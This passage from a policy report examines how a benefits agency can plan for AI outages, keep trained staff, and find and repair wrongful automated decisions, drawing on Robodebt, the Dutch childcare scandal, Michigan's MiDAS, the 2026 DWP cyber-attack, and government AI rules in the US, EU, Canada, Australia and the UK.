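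The same comparison works for a single uncertain case. Let p be the chance that the person qualifies, H the harm of wrongly withholding the payment and L the harm of wrongly making it. Paying does less expected harm when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × L, or equivalently when p is greater than L ÷ (H + L). Suppose missing a £400 payment harms an eligible claimant three times as much as wrongly making it harms taxpayers, perhaps because the claimant would miss the rent. The office should then pay whenever the person is more than 25% likely to qualify.

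A generous default can attract false claims once people know about it, and the errors grow as an outage continues. The office could therefore continue payments automatically only for people it has already paid, and only for one or two payments before someone checks the case. If it later demands overpayments back from people who did nothing wrong, they end up paying for its outage.

### A three-week outage

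The office's staff can manage without its scoring model, but they would struggle more without a tool that does part of their work. Suppose the office also uses an AI assistant that reads documents and drafts decisions for caseworkers to check. With the assistant, 100 caseworkers can process 11,000 applications a week (110 each), compared with 4,000 (40 each) without it.

The office receives 10,000 applications a week, and its backlog grows by 6,000 each week without the assistant. A three-week outage leaves 18,000 applications waiting. Once the assistant returns, the office can process only 1,000 more applications a week than it receives, so the backlog takes 18 weeks to clear, or six weeks for each week of outage.

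The backlog averages 9,000 applications over those 21 weeks, so applicants wait a combined 189,000 extra weeks, and 86% of that waiting happens after the assistant is working again. If staff take the oldest applications first, someone who applies on the last day of the outage waits about eight extra working days. Even if every decision were correct, some applicants would still miss a rent payment or borrow at high interest. Taking urgent cases first protects the people with the least money but makes everyone else wait longer.

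People who are waiting also phone to ask what is happening. If one in ten of the 18,000 called each week and each call took ten minutes, the calls would take 300 hours, as many as eight caseworkers work in a week. If caseworkers had to answer them, they would process 880 fewer applications a week. That would take up nearly all of the office's spare capacity of 1,000 applications a week, and the backlog would hardly shrink. The office should plan for separate phone staff during the recovery as well as the outage.

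An outage could also come at a busy time. In the four weeks after the UK's first Covid-19 lockdown, the number of people claiming Universal Credit rose by about 40%, or 1.2 million, according to evidence published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025). The Department for Work and Pensions planned to move about 10,000 existing staff to processing claims and recruit another 1,500, the Morning Star reported. Even so, on a single day more than 100,000 people were in the online queue to verify their applications. A 40% rise at the benefits office would bring 14,000 applications a week, more than it could process even with the assistant.

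### How many trained staff to keep

Without the assistant, the office would need 250 caseworkers to keep up with 10,000 applications a week. Suppose it had that many before it introduced the assistant, and then cut 150 posts at £40,000 each, saving £6 million a year. If the assistant costs £2 million a year, the net saving is £4 million.

If the office keeps N trained caseworkers, an outage of w weeks creates a backlog of w × (10,000 − 40N). They then clear it at a rate of 110N − 10,000 a week. For a three-week outage, this gives:

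| Trained caseworkers | Processed per week without AI | Backlog | Weeks to clear it | Net saving per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4,000 | 18,000 | 18 | £4 million |
| 110 | 4,400 | 16,800 | 8 | £3.6 million |
| 125 | 5,000 | 15,000 | 4 | £3 million |
| 150 | 6,000 | 12,000 | Just under 2 | £2 million |
| 250 | 10,000 | 0 | 0 | −£2 million |

Keeping 25 extra caseworkers shortens the recovery from 18 weeks to four but reduces the backlog by only a sixth. Most of the benefit comes after the outage, when each extra caseworker can process 110 applications a week instead of 40. Keeping enough staff to avoid any backlog would cost more than the assistant saves.

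Between outages, the extra caseworkers could handle appeals or reinvestigate a sample of refusals. The office needs this work done anyway and could postpone it for a few weeks during an outage. But the figures assume that everyone is at work. If a fifth of staff are usually on leave, ill or in training, the office needs about 31 more people on the payroll to have 25 more at work.

Overtime is cheaper for small gaps. If the original 100 caseworkers worked 10% longer throughout the outage and the recovery, they would do the work of ten extra colleagues. At time and a half, that would cost about £127,000 per outage, compared with £400,000 a year for ten more posts. Staff could not work 25% longer for weeks without making more mistakes, so the office would need to keep extra staff to cover larger gaps.

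Temporary staff are another option, but they need training before they can decide claims. When DWP introduced a cap on household benefits before its IT system was ready, it paid more than £1 million for extra staff to process claims by hand, according to The Independent's *Department for Work and Pensions forced to spend £1m on extra staff*. DWP knew about that delay in advance, but an outage leaves no time to recruit.

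The office should decide how many trained staff to keep before it approves the assistant. If the business case counts all 150 posts as savings, managers will later see every trained person they keep as a failure to deliver those savings.

### Does relying on AI erode skill?

The figure of 40 applications a week depends on caseworkers still remembering how to decide without help. The best-known evidence that this skill can fade comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) reports on experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. Before the centres introduced the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without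 the AI.

The 95% margin of error on that six-point fall is about 4.5 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the study was observational, and a change in the patients or the workload could account for part of the fall. Spotting a growth on a screen is also very different from applying benefit rules. The result is still a reason to check for a similar decline among benefits staff, especially because these doctors were experienced and still did some examinations unaided.

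Suppose caseworkers at the benefits office became a third slower without the assistant, taking 75 minutes per application instead of 56. The office's 100 caseworkers would then process 3,000 applications a week instead of 4,000. A three-week outage would leave a backlog of 21,000, which would take 21 weeks to clear. If the caseworkers also made more mistakes, applicants would appeal some of those decisions while the office was still clearing the backlog.

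### Rehearsing the fallback

Regular manual shifts keep caseworkers in practice. If each caseworker works one day in 20 without the assistant, five of the 100 are on a manual shift on any given day. Each of them processes eight applications that day instead of 22, so the office's weekly capacity falls by 350, to 10,650. New staff could do more of these shifts, because working from the assistant's drafts gives them little practice in reaching decisions themselves.

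To test whether the whole office can manage without the assistant, and not just five people on manual shifts, the office has to switch it off for everyone on an announced date, with someone ready to switch it back on. In one day the office would receive 2,000 applications and process 800, leaving a backlog of 1,200. With manual shifts suspended and spare capacity for 200 applications a day, it would clear the backlog in six working days. On these figures an annual shutdown is manageable, but monthly shutdowns would leave the office catching up for more than a quarter of the year.

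During the rehearsal, the office should check that:

- caseworkers can open the original documents and still have permission to issue decisions
- the manual forms and letters reflect the current law
- phone staff can find the list of people whose cases are urgent
- decisions made by hand are as quick and accurate as the capacity plan assumes.

The office can measure accuracy by mixing in past applications with known outcomes. If caseworkers average 30 applications a week instead of 40, the office should schedule more manual shifts or keep more staff.

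The office should also rehearse losing all its systems at once. A cyber-attack may cut off the case files, email and online accounts along with the AI, and a manual process that starts by opening a file on the same network would fail too. According to Hayes in *‘Massive’ computer failure hits DWP*, staff had to communicate by fax when a crash disabled about 80% of DWP's network. Existing payments continued, but staff struggled to process new and amended claims. The office therefore needs to keep its contact numbers, blank forms and list of urgent cases somewhere outside its network.

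### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

DWP had to use its fallback when it detected a cyber-attack late on Thursday 26 November 2026. The case involves AI only because ministers believe the attackers used it; no AI system that DWP had deployed failed. Martin (2026), in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*, notes that the prime minister did not say what the attack involved or how much of it AI had carried out.

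DWP itself took the affected services offline as a precaution, including Universal Credit, the State Pension, several disability benefits and Tell Us Once, a service for reporting a death. According to Semblen's *UK DWP cyber-attack*, a timeline compiled from news reports, the Universal Credit platform returned on 2 December, after six days, but pensions and Personal Independence Payment (PIP), a disability benefit, were still offline. Access was likely to be intermittent at first.

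Continuing payments automatically seems to have protected most existing claimants. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) normally makes about 2.5 million payments a day, worth £1.3 billion. On the first morning, it promised in *Temporary disruption to some DWP online services* (2026) that regular payments would continue as normal. The first day was an easy test because, according to insiders who spoke to the Guardian, DWP had sent Friday's payments earlier in the week. Some claimants later reported missed or delayed payments, according to Bureau of AI's *UK DWP hack that locked benefits claimants out of online services* (2026).

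It is unclear how many payments were missed. An MP asked for a daily figure, but the minister's reply of 7 December (UK Parliament, *Department for Work and Pensions*, 2026) did not include one. The minister repeated that regular payments were not affected and told anyone with a problem to phone. At DWP's scale, a failure rate of 0.1% would mean 2,500 missed payments a day, so payments could be broadly "as normal" while thousands of people were left without money.

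Staff took over some of the work that claimants usually do online. Self-employed people on Universal Credit must report their earnings every month, so DWP asked them to visit a jobcentre or had a case manager phone them. In another written parliamentary answer, a minister credited "well-rehearsed plans" for the decision to take services offline. DWP could use this fallback because it already had jobcentres and case managers. An agency that had moved entirely online would have had no offices for people to visit.

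The phone lines were a weaker part of the plan. DWP moved 600 civil servants onto them from Monday 30 November, after one working day without the extra help. At an illustrative rate of 40 calls each per day, they could handle 24,000 calls, but if 1% of the 8.4 million Universal Credit claimants had phoned on the same day, there would have been 84,000. DWP also had little spare capacity. In 2023-24 its in-house lines answered only 76% of calls, and it processed 72% of new claims on time, according to the National Audit Office's *DWP customer service* (2024).

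New claimants faced the greatest risk of losing money. Peters (2026) reports in *Universal Credit is back online, but the DWP warns of more disruption* that DWP said nobody would lose out because of things they could not do during the outage. For most benefits, it could keep that promise by backdating claims. But Citizens Advice warned in *If you’ve been affected by the DWP cyber attack* that people could not backdate claims for PIP, Disability Living Allowance or Attendance Allowance. They could still claim by phone, but anyone who could not get through might lose several days' money for good unless DWP made an exception.

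Citizens Advice told people to try again each day and write down when they tried and how long they waited. That leaves claimants to prove that the agency was unavailable, which is hardest for people who are ill or in crisis. An agency could instead host a short form on a separate system that records a person's name, contact details and the date. Staff could take the full application later and use the recorded date as the claim date.

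## Finding and repairing wrong decisions

Switching off a faulty model prevents new errors, but it doesn't help people whom the agency has already refused, fined or put in debt. Many of them don't know that a fault caused their problem, so the agency has to find them.

### The order of repair

Once the agency has contained the fault, it should:

1. Suspend the consequences. Staff pause any debt collection, deductions and sanctions that may result from a faulty decision, and extend the deadlines for appeals. Suppose 500 people are repaying £25 a week. A four-week pause postpones £50,000, which the agency can still collect later from those who owe it. Australia's Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), an inquiry into unlawful welfare debts, recommended that officials stop recovering a debt while the person disputes it, unless the law expressly lets them continue. An agency that has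 found a fault should also pause collection from people who have not complained.
2. Identify everyone affected. The list should include people who have since moved, left the benefit or died.
3. Reverse the wrong decisions without waiting for appeals. Each person gets a new decision and a plain explanation of what was wrong with the old one.
4. Compensate. Back payments restore only the money itself, but the person may also have paid bank charges, borrowed at high interest or lost a home. The agency can pay a standard sum for common losses quickly and assess larger ones individually.
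5. Correct the records that other bodies hold. A debt collector, credit agency or tax office may have a copy of the wrong decision. The agency should tell each of them and ask for confirmation that they have corrected it.

These steps can overlap. A family facing eviction should get its money before the agency has finished the list.

### The logs that make repair possible

For every case, the benefits office in our example needs to have saved:

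| Record | What it lets the office do |
|---|---|
| Model version, settings and instructions | List the decisions made under the faulty version |
| Inputs, exactly as the model received them | Rerun each case through the corrected version |
| Output, including the score and threshold | See what the reviewer saw, and compare it with the new result |
| Reviewer's action, with the time and reason | Find out whether the fault changed the decision |
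| Letters, debts and data sent to others | Stop the consequences and correct the copies |

Suppose the office knows that a fault lasted four working days but did not record which version handled each application. If it can only narrow the dates to a four-week period, it must search 40,000 decisions instead of 8,000.

The office should keep these logs for at least as long as it can collect a debt based on them. They contain sensitive personal information, so it should also restrict access to them and delete them when that period ends.

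### Finding 160 people among 8,000

Suppose the office made 8,000 decisions under a faulty update, and 160 of them (2%) were wrong to the claimant's disadvantage. Re-examining every file at half an hour each would take 4,000 hours, or nearly 11 weeks for ten people. At £40,000 a year per post, that would cost about £82,000, or just over £500 for each wrong decision.

The office could instead search for the cases most likely to be wrong. If the update misread weekly payslips, staff might find 1,200 people with such payslips, including 136 of the 160. Or it could write to all 8,000 people and invite them to ask for a review. In a 2015 pilot for Robodebt, about 60% of people never responded to the department's attempts to contact them. If 40% of the wronged claimants replied to the office, along with 5% of the others, the results would be:

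| Method | Files to re-examine | Hours | Wrong decisions found | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full review | 8,000 | 4,000 | Up to 160 | People whose files don't contain the fact that would reveal the error |
| Targeted search | 1,200 | 600 | 136 | People whose records don't match the search |
| Open invitation | 456 | 228 | 64 | People who have moved, distrust the office or believe the decision was right |

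A letter offering money might get a better response than one about a possible debt, but the people who don't reply are likely to include those in the most difficulty.

The fault itself can also cause a targeted search to miss people. If the update recorded some weekly pay as monthly, a search of the recorded data for "weekly" would exclude the people affected. Staff should search the original documents, or rerun all 8,000 saved applications through the corrected model and re-examine every case where the result changes. A rerun still misses cases where both versions give the same wrong result.

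The best plan is probably to start with the targeted search and then check a random sample of the rest. In this example, the search would leave 24 wrong decisions among the other 6,800 files. Checking 400 of those files would take 200 hours and have about a 77% chance of finding at least one. Even if staff found none, there could still be up to about 50 wrong decisions by the rule of three, so the office should also send everyone the invitation.

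### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government wrongly accused hundreds of thousands of people of owing it money. The Department of Human Services compared the income people had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. Where the two differed, the department often spread the annual figure evenly across the year. This method, called income averaging, is reliable only if the person's income was steady.

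Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year. She then loses her job and correctly reports no income while she claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights. Averaging her income over the year makes it look as if she earned A$1,000 every fortnight. If each A$2 of income reduces her benefit by A$1, she appears to owe A$500 for each fortnight on benefits, or A$6,500 in total, when she actually owes nothing.

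Officials knew about the problem before the scheme began. In an internal analysis from 2014, just over 95% of the debts calculated by averaging differed from the amount staff calculated by hand, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's summary of the Royal Commission's report. That year, a government lawyer also advised that such debts might not be consistent with the law. Officials then removed any explicit mention of averaging from the proposal that went to ministers.

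Later warnings did not stop the scheme either. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, raised concerns with managers in 2016 and with the department's head in January 2017. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in 2017, but officials deceived the investigators. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that one official had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by misleading the Ombudsman, and another by misleading colleagues in 2015. The commission referred neither official to prosecutors, because there was too little admissible evidence.

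The government stopped basing debts solely on averaging in November 2019, after its Solicitor-General had advised on whether the method was lawful. In 2020 it settled a class action and reduced to zero every debt calculated wholly or partly by averaging. The New Daily (2023) reported a settlement of A$1.2 billion and more than A$750 million wrongly recovered from 381,000 people. SBS News' *Robodebt referrals will not be pursued by federal corruption watchdog* puts the amount recovered at A$721 million, from around 400,000 people. The government had budgeted for the scheme to save A$4.8 billion, but the Royal Commission estimated that it saved A$406 million and cost A$971 million.

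The Royal Commission uncovered information that the 2020 settlement had not taken into account, and a second settlement followed. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 registered claimants, an average of A$3,800 each, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). That brought the cost to the government to more than A$2.4 billion. The government had wrongly recovered money from about three times as many people as registered. The two groups may not match exactly, but the gap suggests how many people a scheme can miss if it requires them to register.

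Claimants could have lost part of this compensation if the government had counted it as income when calculating their benefits. AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reported that a new law would exempt it from income tests and tax, and that claimants should receive their money before the end of 2026. Parliament passed the law in September, according to OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026). The company that funded the class action was still disputing its own payout from the settlement and had appealed (Caulfield (2026), in *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*).

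### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents a contribution towards childcare and reclaims it if they turn out not to qualify. From 2013 it used a model trained on past cases to score applications by risk, and staff checked those with the highest scores. Not having Dutch nationality raised an applicant's score. Officials also investigated whole groups of parents for using the same childcare agency.

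The tax authority could withdraw a family's entire childcare benefit for the year over a missing document or a small unpaid part of the childcare bill. Many families had to repay tens of thousands of euros, and those judged to have acted deliberately or with gross negligence could not get an ordinary repayment plan. Some families lost their homes. The authority also kept a list of about 270,000 people with possible links to fraud and shared some of this information with other public bodies, so a false suspicion could affect someone's dealings with those bodies too. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee called the affair an "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned the following month.

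The government set aside €500 million for repairs in March 2020. It later promised each affected parent at least €30,000, whatever their loss, to get money to people quickly. About 70,000 people applied before the deadline at the end of 2023, and by 2025 the authorities had recognised more than 40,000 as victims. The flat payments alone therefore came to at least €1.2 billion. The government also took on many of the victims' debts and compensated their children. Forecasts of the total cost rose to more than ten times the original budget.

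The scheme was slow as well as expensive. Staff first checked quickly whether a parent was a victim, then reviewed the whole case, often reconstructing files about ten years old. Parents who had lost more than the standard amounts could ask for a further assessment. Thousands were still waiting for a final decision in 2025. The flat payment was a sensible response to urgent need, but it was large enough to give people a strong reason to apply even if they were unsure whether they qualified, and staff had to check every application.

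### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. MiDAS compared claimants' records with employers' wage reports. The reports often gave one figure for a whole quarter, which MiDAS could spread evenly across the weeks, much as Robodebt spread annual income across fortnights. When the figures did not match, the agency sent the claimant a questionnaire. Failing to reply within ten days could lead to an automatic finding of fraud.

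The agency demanded the benefits back plus a penalty of four times that amount, so someone accused of wrongly receiving $2,000 could owe $10,000 before interest. It also took money from people's wages and tax refunds. It had falsely accused about 40,000 people by August 2015, when it stopped making these findings without human involvement.

The state later reviewed 22,427 fully automated findings of fraud and concluded that 93% were wrong. It also reviewed about 31,000 findings in which staff had played some part, and 44% of those were wrong, leaving more than 13,000 people falsely accused. Human involvement may have reduced the error rate, although the two sets of cases could have differed in other ways.

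The state refunded about $21 million, but claimants had to sue for their other losses, which they did in 2015. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court rejected the state's argument that they had acted too late, and in 2022 it rejected the argument that they could not claim damages. In October 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle the case.

### Did it matter which systems used machine learning?

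Of the three systems, only the Dutch risk model learned from data. It influenced whom officials investigated, but the law and the officials' harsh reading of it made the consequences ruinous. Robodebt used simple arithmetic, and MiDAS applied fixed rules. A woman with a false debt of A$6,500 is just as badly off whether the mistake came from a formula that anyone could check or a model that learned from data. An agency should therefore provide the same redress for errors from any kind of software.

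The type of system affects how the agency finds errors. Staff can recalculate a fixed-rule decision if they have the rule and the inputs. They need the exact version of a learned model to reproduce its result, and the supplier may have retired that version.

### Why appeals did not stop the harm

In all three cases, people could appeal, but they often had to prove their innocence and lacked the evidence to do it. Robodebt covered payments going back to 2010-11, so some people needed payslips from employers that had closed years before. Joel Townsend, an administrative law specialist quoted by LSJ, said the scheme in effect made recipients prove whether a debt existed. Dutch parents had to document every childcare cost, and MiDAS claimants had to disprove an intention to deceive.

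People also did not know what they had to answer. Dutch officials often failed to tell parents which document was missing or why they were under investigation. Michigan's notices did not explain the calculation behind an accusation. A Robodebt letter might ask someone to confirm their annual income without making clear that the department would average it, so a person who confirmed the correct total could receive a false debt.

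Deadlines made this worse. Michigan claimants had 30 days to appeal, but the agency put many notices in online accounts that people no longer checked because they had gone back to work. Dutch parents had six weeks to object, which was little use to those who first had to find out what to object to.

The people with the strongest reason to appeal were often the least able to do so. Someone who has just lost their wages or savings may have to cover food and rent before they can look for a lawyer. Felicity de Somerville, a mother in Melbourne, had A$11,500 taken from her bank account without warning, according to AAP's *'Grossly disappointing'*. The Royal Commission also heard from the mothers of two young men who died by suicide after the government pursued them for debts.

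Even successful appeals did little for other claimants. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that tribunals repeatedly ruled against averaging while the scheme continued. Shorten, a minister in the government that replaced the one responsible, says in *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission* that these rulings began in 2016. The official in charge of internal reviews admitted she had never read a significant ruling from 2017, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). The tribunal did not routinely publish such rulings, so other claimants could not easily use them. When one woman took her case to the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated her debt within days and tried to avoid a ruling on averaging. Dutch courts gave parents even less help, because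 the highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019.

The Royal Commission recommended that the responsible departments identify significant tribunal rulings and report them to senior officials, and that the tribunal publish them. Similarly, the benefits office could have someone read every appeal it loses and check whether the reason applies to other cases.

### Should the agency have to prove its case?

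One proposed reform would make the agency prove a debt or an accusation of fraud before it takes any money. The agency is usually better placed to do this because it may have the power to demand records from employers and banks. But people making new applications know more about their own circumstances than the agency does, so it is reasonable to ask them for evidence as long as staff help those who can't easily get it.

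Checking whether people owe a suspected debt costs money. Suppose the benefits office suspects 1,000 debts averaging £2,000, of which 60% are real, and proving or disproving each takes six hours. The work would cost about £123,000, roughly a tenth of the £1.2 million actually owed. At these rates, suspected debts below about £205 would not be worth pursuing, so taxpayers would lose some money that people should repay. But demanding money without proof can also be expensive, as Robodebt showed.

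Another objection is that people who hide income would get away with it more easily. The risk is greatest for cash earnings, which leave few records. The agency could still investigate suspicious cases and draw conclusions from a refusal to answer, once it had shown that the person received a clear question and could respond. The burden of proof should not depend on how common fraud is, but politicians can exaggerate the problem. The Royal Commission found that the evidence before it showed very little fraud in the Australian welfare system.

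### When to reverse decisions automatically

A stronger proposal would require an agency to reverse every decision made by a faulty method, without examining each case first. Australia did this in 2020 when it cancelled all averaged debts. Some of the people whose debts were cancelled had probably been overpaid and did owe money, even if the amount was wrong.

On money alone, automatically reversing decisions is cheaper than re-examining them when (1 − e) × L is less than r, where e is the share of decisions that are wrong, L is the cost of wrongly reversing a sound decision, and r is the cost of re-examining a file. In the targeted group at the benefits office, 136 of 1,200 decisions are wrong, or about 11%. If L is £400, automatic reversal would waste about £355 per case on average, while the half hour of staff time needed to re-examine a file costs about £10. The office should re-examine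 these files, starting with those of the people in greatest hardship.

Automatic reversal makes sense at a lower error rate when proof is harder to find. If staff needed ten hours to trace old wage records for each case, r would be about £205, and automatic reversal would be cheaper whenever more than about 49% of the decisions were wrong. Delay also harms people waiting for money they should never have lost, which justifies automatic reversal at a still lower error rate. If the method was unlawful, the agency should cancel the debts regardless of this calculation and start again only where it has proper evidence.

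Automatic reversal carries less risk of fraud than a large flat payment open to anyone who applies, because the agency identifies the affected people from its own records and returns a known amount. The agency can therefore return the money automatically and ask for evidence only when someone claims further losses. For small claims, such as a £30 bank charge, checking the evidence would cost more than paying the claim.

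## What governments require and how far agencies comply

The benefits office in the example has its own reasons to test its model, monitor it and repair its mistakes. Governments also require some of these steps. These were the main AI-specific rules for public bodies in December 2026:

| Rules | Apply to | Main dates | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: memorandum M-25-21 | Federal agencies, but not states or cities | High-impact AI had to comply by 3 April 2026 | The agency must stop using the AI |
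| EU: AI Act | Providers and deployers, public and private | 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products | Regulators can order corrections or withdrawal and impose fines, but each country decides whether to fine public bodies |
| Canada: Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Federal departments | Older systems had until 24 June 2026 to meet the 2025 version | The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee, can take any measure that the law on public finances allows |
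| Australia: AI policy and technical standard | Most federal agencies | The policy's second version took effect on 15 December 2025, with some duties phased in later | No set penalty |
| UK: Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard | Central departments and some other public bodies | Already in force | No set penalty |

General law also applies, and it can be stricter. In 2020 the Court of Appeal in London ruled that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully, partly because the force had not done enough to check whether the software was biased by race or sex. The court relied on equality, privacy and data protection law.

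### The seven US practices

Vought's memorandum covers federal executive agencies, including independent regulators. It excludes national security systems, and intelligence agencies are exempt from its rules on high-impact AI. It also does not bind the states, which run unemployment insurance and food assistance. The memorandum would not have covered Michigan's MiDAS, both because a state ran the system and because it applied fixed rules.

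An agency with high-impact AI must follow seven minimum practices:

| Practice | What the agency must do | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Test for the results expected in real use, and plan how to reduce the risks | None |
| Impact assessment | Complete it before release and update it periodically | None |
| Monitoring | Look for harm, changes to the system and changes in how staff use it | Testing and human review "where feasible" |
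| Training | Train and assess operators on the specific system | The agency decides how often |
| Human oversight | Provide oversight suited to the use, and a fail-safe | Fail-safe only "when practicable" |
| Appeals | Give people a timely human review and a chance to appeal | "When appropriate" |
| Feedback | Let users and the public comment, and use what they say | "Where appropriate" |

The qualifications make sense in some cases, since an automatic safety mechanism may have to act before anyone could approve it. But they also let an agency decide for itself that an appeal is inappropriate.

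Agencies had a year to document that they followed these practices. An agency must "safely discontinue" any high-impact use that does not comply. Vought separately requires agencies to have a plan for switching off high-impact AI that performs badly, and to stop using it if they cannot reduce the risks enough. The illustrative benefits office could comply by switching off its scoring model, but an office that depended on AI to draft its decisions would first need a fallback.

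The memorandum carries no fines and creates no rights for the public, so a claimant cannot sue an agency just for breaching it. The White House budget office (OMB) can ask agencies for evidence. Otherwise, enforcement depends mainly on auditors, inspectors general, Congress and the press. OMB's guidance also did not fully address eight of ten privacy problems that experts had identified, according to GAO, the federal auditor.

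### What the EU will require, and when

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Regulation 2026/1744) postponed most of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, it entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before duties for stand-alone systems were due to start. Duties for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices in a public hospital, now start in August 2028.

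An agency that uses a stand-alone high-risk system will have to:

- follow the provider's instructions, and give oversight to trained people with the authority to act
- check that the data it feeds in are relevant and representative, as far as it controls them
- monitor the system, and suspend it and tell the provider and the regulator if it may be dangerous
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months
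- register its use in an EU database
- tell people that the system plays a part in decisions about them, and explain that part if they ask.

Six months of logs will often not be enough to repair the harm. Robodebt letters asked people about income from years earlier, and an agency that had deleted its logs would be unable to rerun those cases.

Public bodies in the EU must also assess how most stand-alone high-risk systems would affect fundamental rights before first using them. The assessment describes how and how often the agency will use the system, which groups it could harm and how, who will oversee it, and what the agency will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. The agency must send the results to the national regulator but does not need its approval to go ahead. The regulator is outside the agency, whereas the independent reviewer in the US works for the same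 agency.

Providers must follow a written plan for monitoring their systems after sale. The Commission must publish guidance with a template for the plan by 2 September 2027, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*. Providers will then have three months before the duty applies.

Many systems will have even longer to comply. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that a system on the market before December 2027 comes under the high-risk rules only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If the illustrative office were in the EU and bought its model in November 2027, it could process nearly 1.4 million applications between December 2027 and August 2030 without meeting the new rules. A major update from the supplier could end that grace period early, so the office should ask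 the supplier which updates it would treat as substantial modifications.

Some duties already apply. The EU's AI Act has banned certain practices, including some forms of social scoring, since February 2025, and has required new chatbots to make clear that they are machines, unless that is obvious, since August 2026. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, still restricts decisions that software makes alone.

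### Canada, Australia and the UK

Canada's directive covers any technology that assists or replaces an official's judgement, including software that follows fixed rules. It would therefore cover a system like Robodebt, which the US memorandum would not. A department must complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before it starts using a system. It must also test for bias, tell people that software will help decide their case, give them a meaningful explanation of the decision afterwards and offer a way to challenge it. Higher impact levels bring further duties, such as review by outside experts. The 2025 amendments gave departments until June 2026 to bring older systems into line.

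Australia's policy on government use of AI requires agencies to name an official accountable for carrying it out and to publish a statement about how they use AI. The policy's second version adds an internal register of the uses it covers, a named owner for each use and an impact assessment. Defence and the intelligence agencies are exempt. The government encouraged, but did not require, agencies to apply the more detailed technical standard, which gained an addendum on AI agents in 2026.

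The UK has no general AI statute. Departments have guidance such as the AI Risk Management Toolkit, and they must publish a transparency record for any algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or deals with the public directly. The binding duties come from other laws. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, an organisation that makes a significant decision about someone by software alone must tell the person and let them comment, contest the decision and have a human reconsider it. The Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, can impose fines.

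A minister told Parliament in a written answer that the UK government does not centrally track departments' use of AI models. This matters most when a model fails or a supplier withdraws it, as Anthropic did with two models in June 2026. Officials would have to ask each department whether it used the model, and some departments might first have to ask their own suppliers.

### The US deadline as a test

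The deadline of 3 April 2026 showed how agencies respond when a rule tells them to comply or switch off. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* asked 28 agencies what they had done and checked the lists of AI uses, called inventories, that agencies have to publish each year. Some of them were in these positions that month:

| Position | Agencies |
|---|---|
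| Reported full compliance | Veterans Affairs (90 deployed high-impact uses), Labor (one) |
| Had high-impact uses with steps unfinished or missing from the inventory | NASA, State, Environmental Protection Agency |
| Moved uses out of the high-impact class | Energy (two), Environmental Protection Agency (one) |
| Listed no high-impact uses | National Science Foundation, Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Small Business Administration |
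| Published an inventory without risk levels | General Services Administration |
| Published no update and did not reply | Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, Homeland Security |

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) had by far the most to do, filling in nine compliance fields for each of its 90 uses, which include tools that help doctors read colonoscopies and breast scans. It also had four other high-impact uses, about 4% of the total, which it retired or moved back to an earlier stage. FedScoop does not report whether those four failed a test or only lacked paperwork.

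A completed field shows only that an agency wrote an answer, which may lack detail. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's AI policy, found less detail about safeguards in VA's 2025 entries than in those from 2024. She told FedScoop, for *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, that VA might still be taking the same care without publishing it. Nearly all of VA's automated decisions on survivors' claims had a legal or procedural defect, but these practices may not apply to those decisions because VA automates them with fixed rules.

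Labor and NASA said they had paused, discontinued or removed uses that did not meet the requirements. The State Department said it had withdrawn nothing, although its new inventory listed one high-impact pilot as retired. So the deadline led agencies to stop some uses, but nobody has published how many they stopped or why.

The record was poor across government. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that over 85% of deployed high-impact uses in the 2025 inventories lacked some required information about safeguards. Agencies had compiled many of those entries before the deadline, so the figure reflects how unprepared they were more than how many broke the rule. MeriTalk's *DOJ says AI use cases grew nearly 31% in 2025*, also published before the deadline, reported that the Department of Justice's FBI had not completed an impact assessment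 for any of its nine high-impact uses.

Lack of staff is a better excuse for not complying than lack of notice. The memorandum gave agencies a year, and the previous administration had introduced similar practices in March 2024. But Brookings found that the government had advertised only 160 full-time jobs requiring AI expertise since the start of 2025. Contractors also helped to develop 72% of the deployed uses for which agencies gave this information, so staff often have to get the evidence for an assessment from somebody else. In October, an IT official at the Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). Human oversight is one of the seven practices, so an agency without the staff to oversee a high-impact system has to find staff, obtain a waiver or stop using the system.

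### Leaving the high-impact class

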